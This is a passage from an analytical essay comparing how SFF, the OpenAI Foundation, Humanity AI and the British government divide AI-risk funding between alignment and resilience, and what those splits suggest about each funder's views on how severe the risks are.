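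Tallinn's own beliefs are even harder to identify because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relied on twelve evaluators in 2025. At Tallinn's request, SFF's $21.29 million total for an earlier round included $9.62 million recommended by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* also calls for the Main Track to support freedom, fairness and "many other values". SFF's approach resembles Coefficient's worldview diversification, but it divides money among judges rather than causes.

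Unlike most funders, SFF has its evaluators' marginal utility curves. If it published them, outsiders could compare their slopes at the amounts SFF paid, without having to assume a logarithm. The curves would still combine severity with applicant quality.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has never published how it divides its resilience money, so only its choice of areas can be compared with its views. All four areas fit its stated strategy of tackling large, near-term risks. AI companies also fund model safety themselves, which gives the foundation a reason to fund other work even if alignment is the most important problem.

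Paul Christiano, who joined the board in September, is much more pessimistic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it before alignment methods become more reliable, and he says most people could die. The foundation's largest known programme in 2026 is life sciences, with over $225 million, though a board that shared his view might be expected to put alignment well ahead of everything else.

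This comparison is unfair because Christiano is one director among several and joined three months after the foundation published its strategy. The prediction is also conditional, and someone who believes it could try to prevent the outcome by slowing OpenAI down, which the board can do without making a grant.

The foundation's mission also includes spreading the benefits of AI, so it can fund medical research for reasons unrelated to risk. Reputation may matter too, because grants for Alzheimer's research and children's welfare are easier to defend to the public than grants for theorists who study superintelligence, especially for a charity that controls an AI company. The foundation had publicly named only three people on its resilience team by November, so it may have started with the projects that were easiest to approve.

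Publishing the split would not help much. If model safety received $10 million or $100 million, all of it for alignment, the 2026 alignment column would rise from $466 million to $476 million or $566 million. The value the model implies for alignment would differ by only 19% between the two cases, although the foundation would have made very different choices. The written reasons for the grants would be better evidence.

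### Humanity AI

Humanity AI's members say little about how likely a catastrophe is. They say that ordinary people should have more control over AI, and they fund groups that work towards this. This doesn't show whether they think extinction is improbable or think others should work on preventing it.

The model can't settle this either, because Humanity AI gave nothing to alignment, which puts only an upper bound on how much it values that work. If the near-term total for 2026 is the $2.5 million that could be sorted, the coalition could value alignment up to 186 times as highly as near-term harm mitigation and still be right to give it nothing. If the total is $1 billion, because courts, schools and labour ministries also deal with these harms, the limit falls to just under half as highly. The first limit is compatible with great fear of extinction, while the second would suggest that members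 give extinction fairly low priority.

The coalition may also be doing more about catastrophe than its language suggests. It objects to a handful of companies making the decisions about AI, which is a milder form of the extreme concentration of power that Rosenfeld fears. A law that gave workers and voters a say over powerful systems could reduce both. On this reading, Humanity AI and Coefficient differ more in how bad they say the dangers could become than in which dangers they work on.

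Humanity AI's members have reasons to avoid extinction research besides their beliefs about severity. Ten foundations have to agree on how to spend the pooled fund, which favours projects that none of them finds strange. Most members also have staff who know labour, education or the arts, and few who could judge a proof about neural networks. Berger told Smith that "being weird is a cost" for a funder, and it probably does more harm to a foundation with a long reputation in civil rights than to one that began by funding unusual causes. Cari Tuna argued in an interview with Stanford PACS that the freedom to take risks is one of philanthropy's most underused advantages. Humanity AI could use more of that freedom without changing its beliefs about severity.

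### The British government

About 82% of the money in the British AI Security Institute's three grant programmes goes to alignment research, so someone who saw only those grants would think that officials mainly feared losing control of AI. But 71% of Britain's October 2026 package goes to resilience, and from that alone the same reader would think that they mainly feared cyberattacks and epidemics. Together, the two budgets provide about ten times as much for resilience as for alignment.

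Each budget matches something the government has said. Ministers report a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the department's list of main risks includes many failures a country can recover from. The directors of the institute, which runs the alignment grants, worry that AI could advance beyond human control. These are different people with different jobs, so the total doesn't reflect a single British belief about severity.

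The institute's decision not to run another round of the Alignment Project in 2026 is harder to reconcile with official warnings. If its directors are right to doubt current safety techniques, that is a reason to do more alignment research. The departures to Resolution may have influenced the decision more than beliefs about severity did. Berger told Smith that government institutes in Britain and the United States have had trouble keeping staff.

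Britain also has a good reason to spend more on resilience even if ministers fear loss of control most. A proof that a training method is safe would protect Britain whoever paid for it, so the government can benefit from Coefficient's alignment grants. But a backup system in an American hospital doesn't protect a British one. In the model, y_i for alignment is the whole world's spending, while y_i for resilience is mostly what Britain itself spends.

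Law and politics push the same way. Ministers are responsible for hospitals and emergency services whatever they think of superintelligence, and voters will blame them for an outage long before anyone can tell whether alignment research has worked. Tuna similarly told Stanford PACS that governments need to justify their decisions to voters, while philanthropy has more freedom.

The Treasury announced the October package before the institute's directors sent Andy Burnham their warning in November, so the package isn't evidence of how ministers responded. The institute's extra £120 million may be a better test, because the government has not yet said how much of it will go to alignment.
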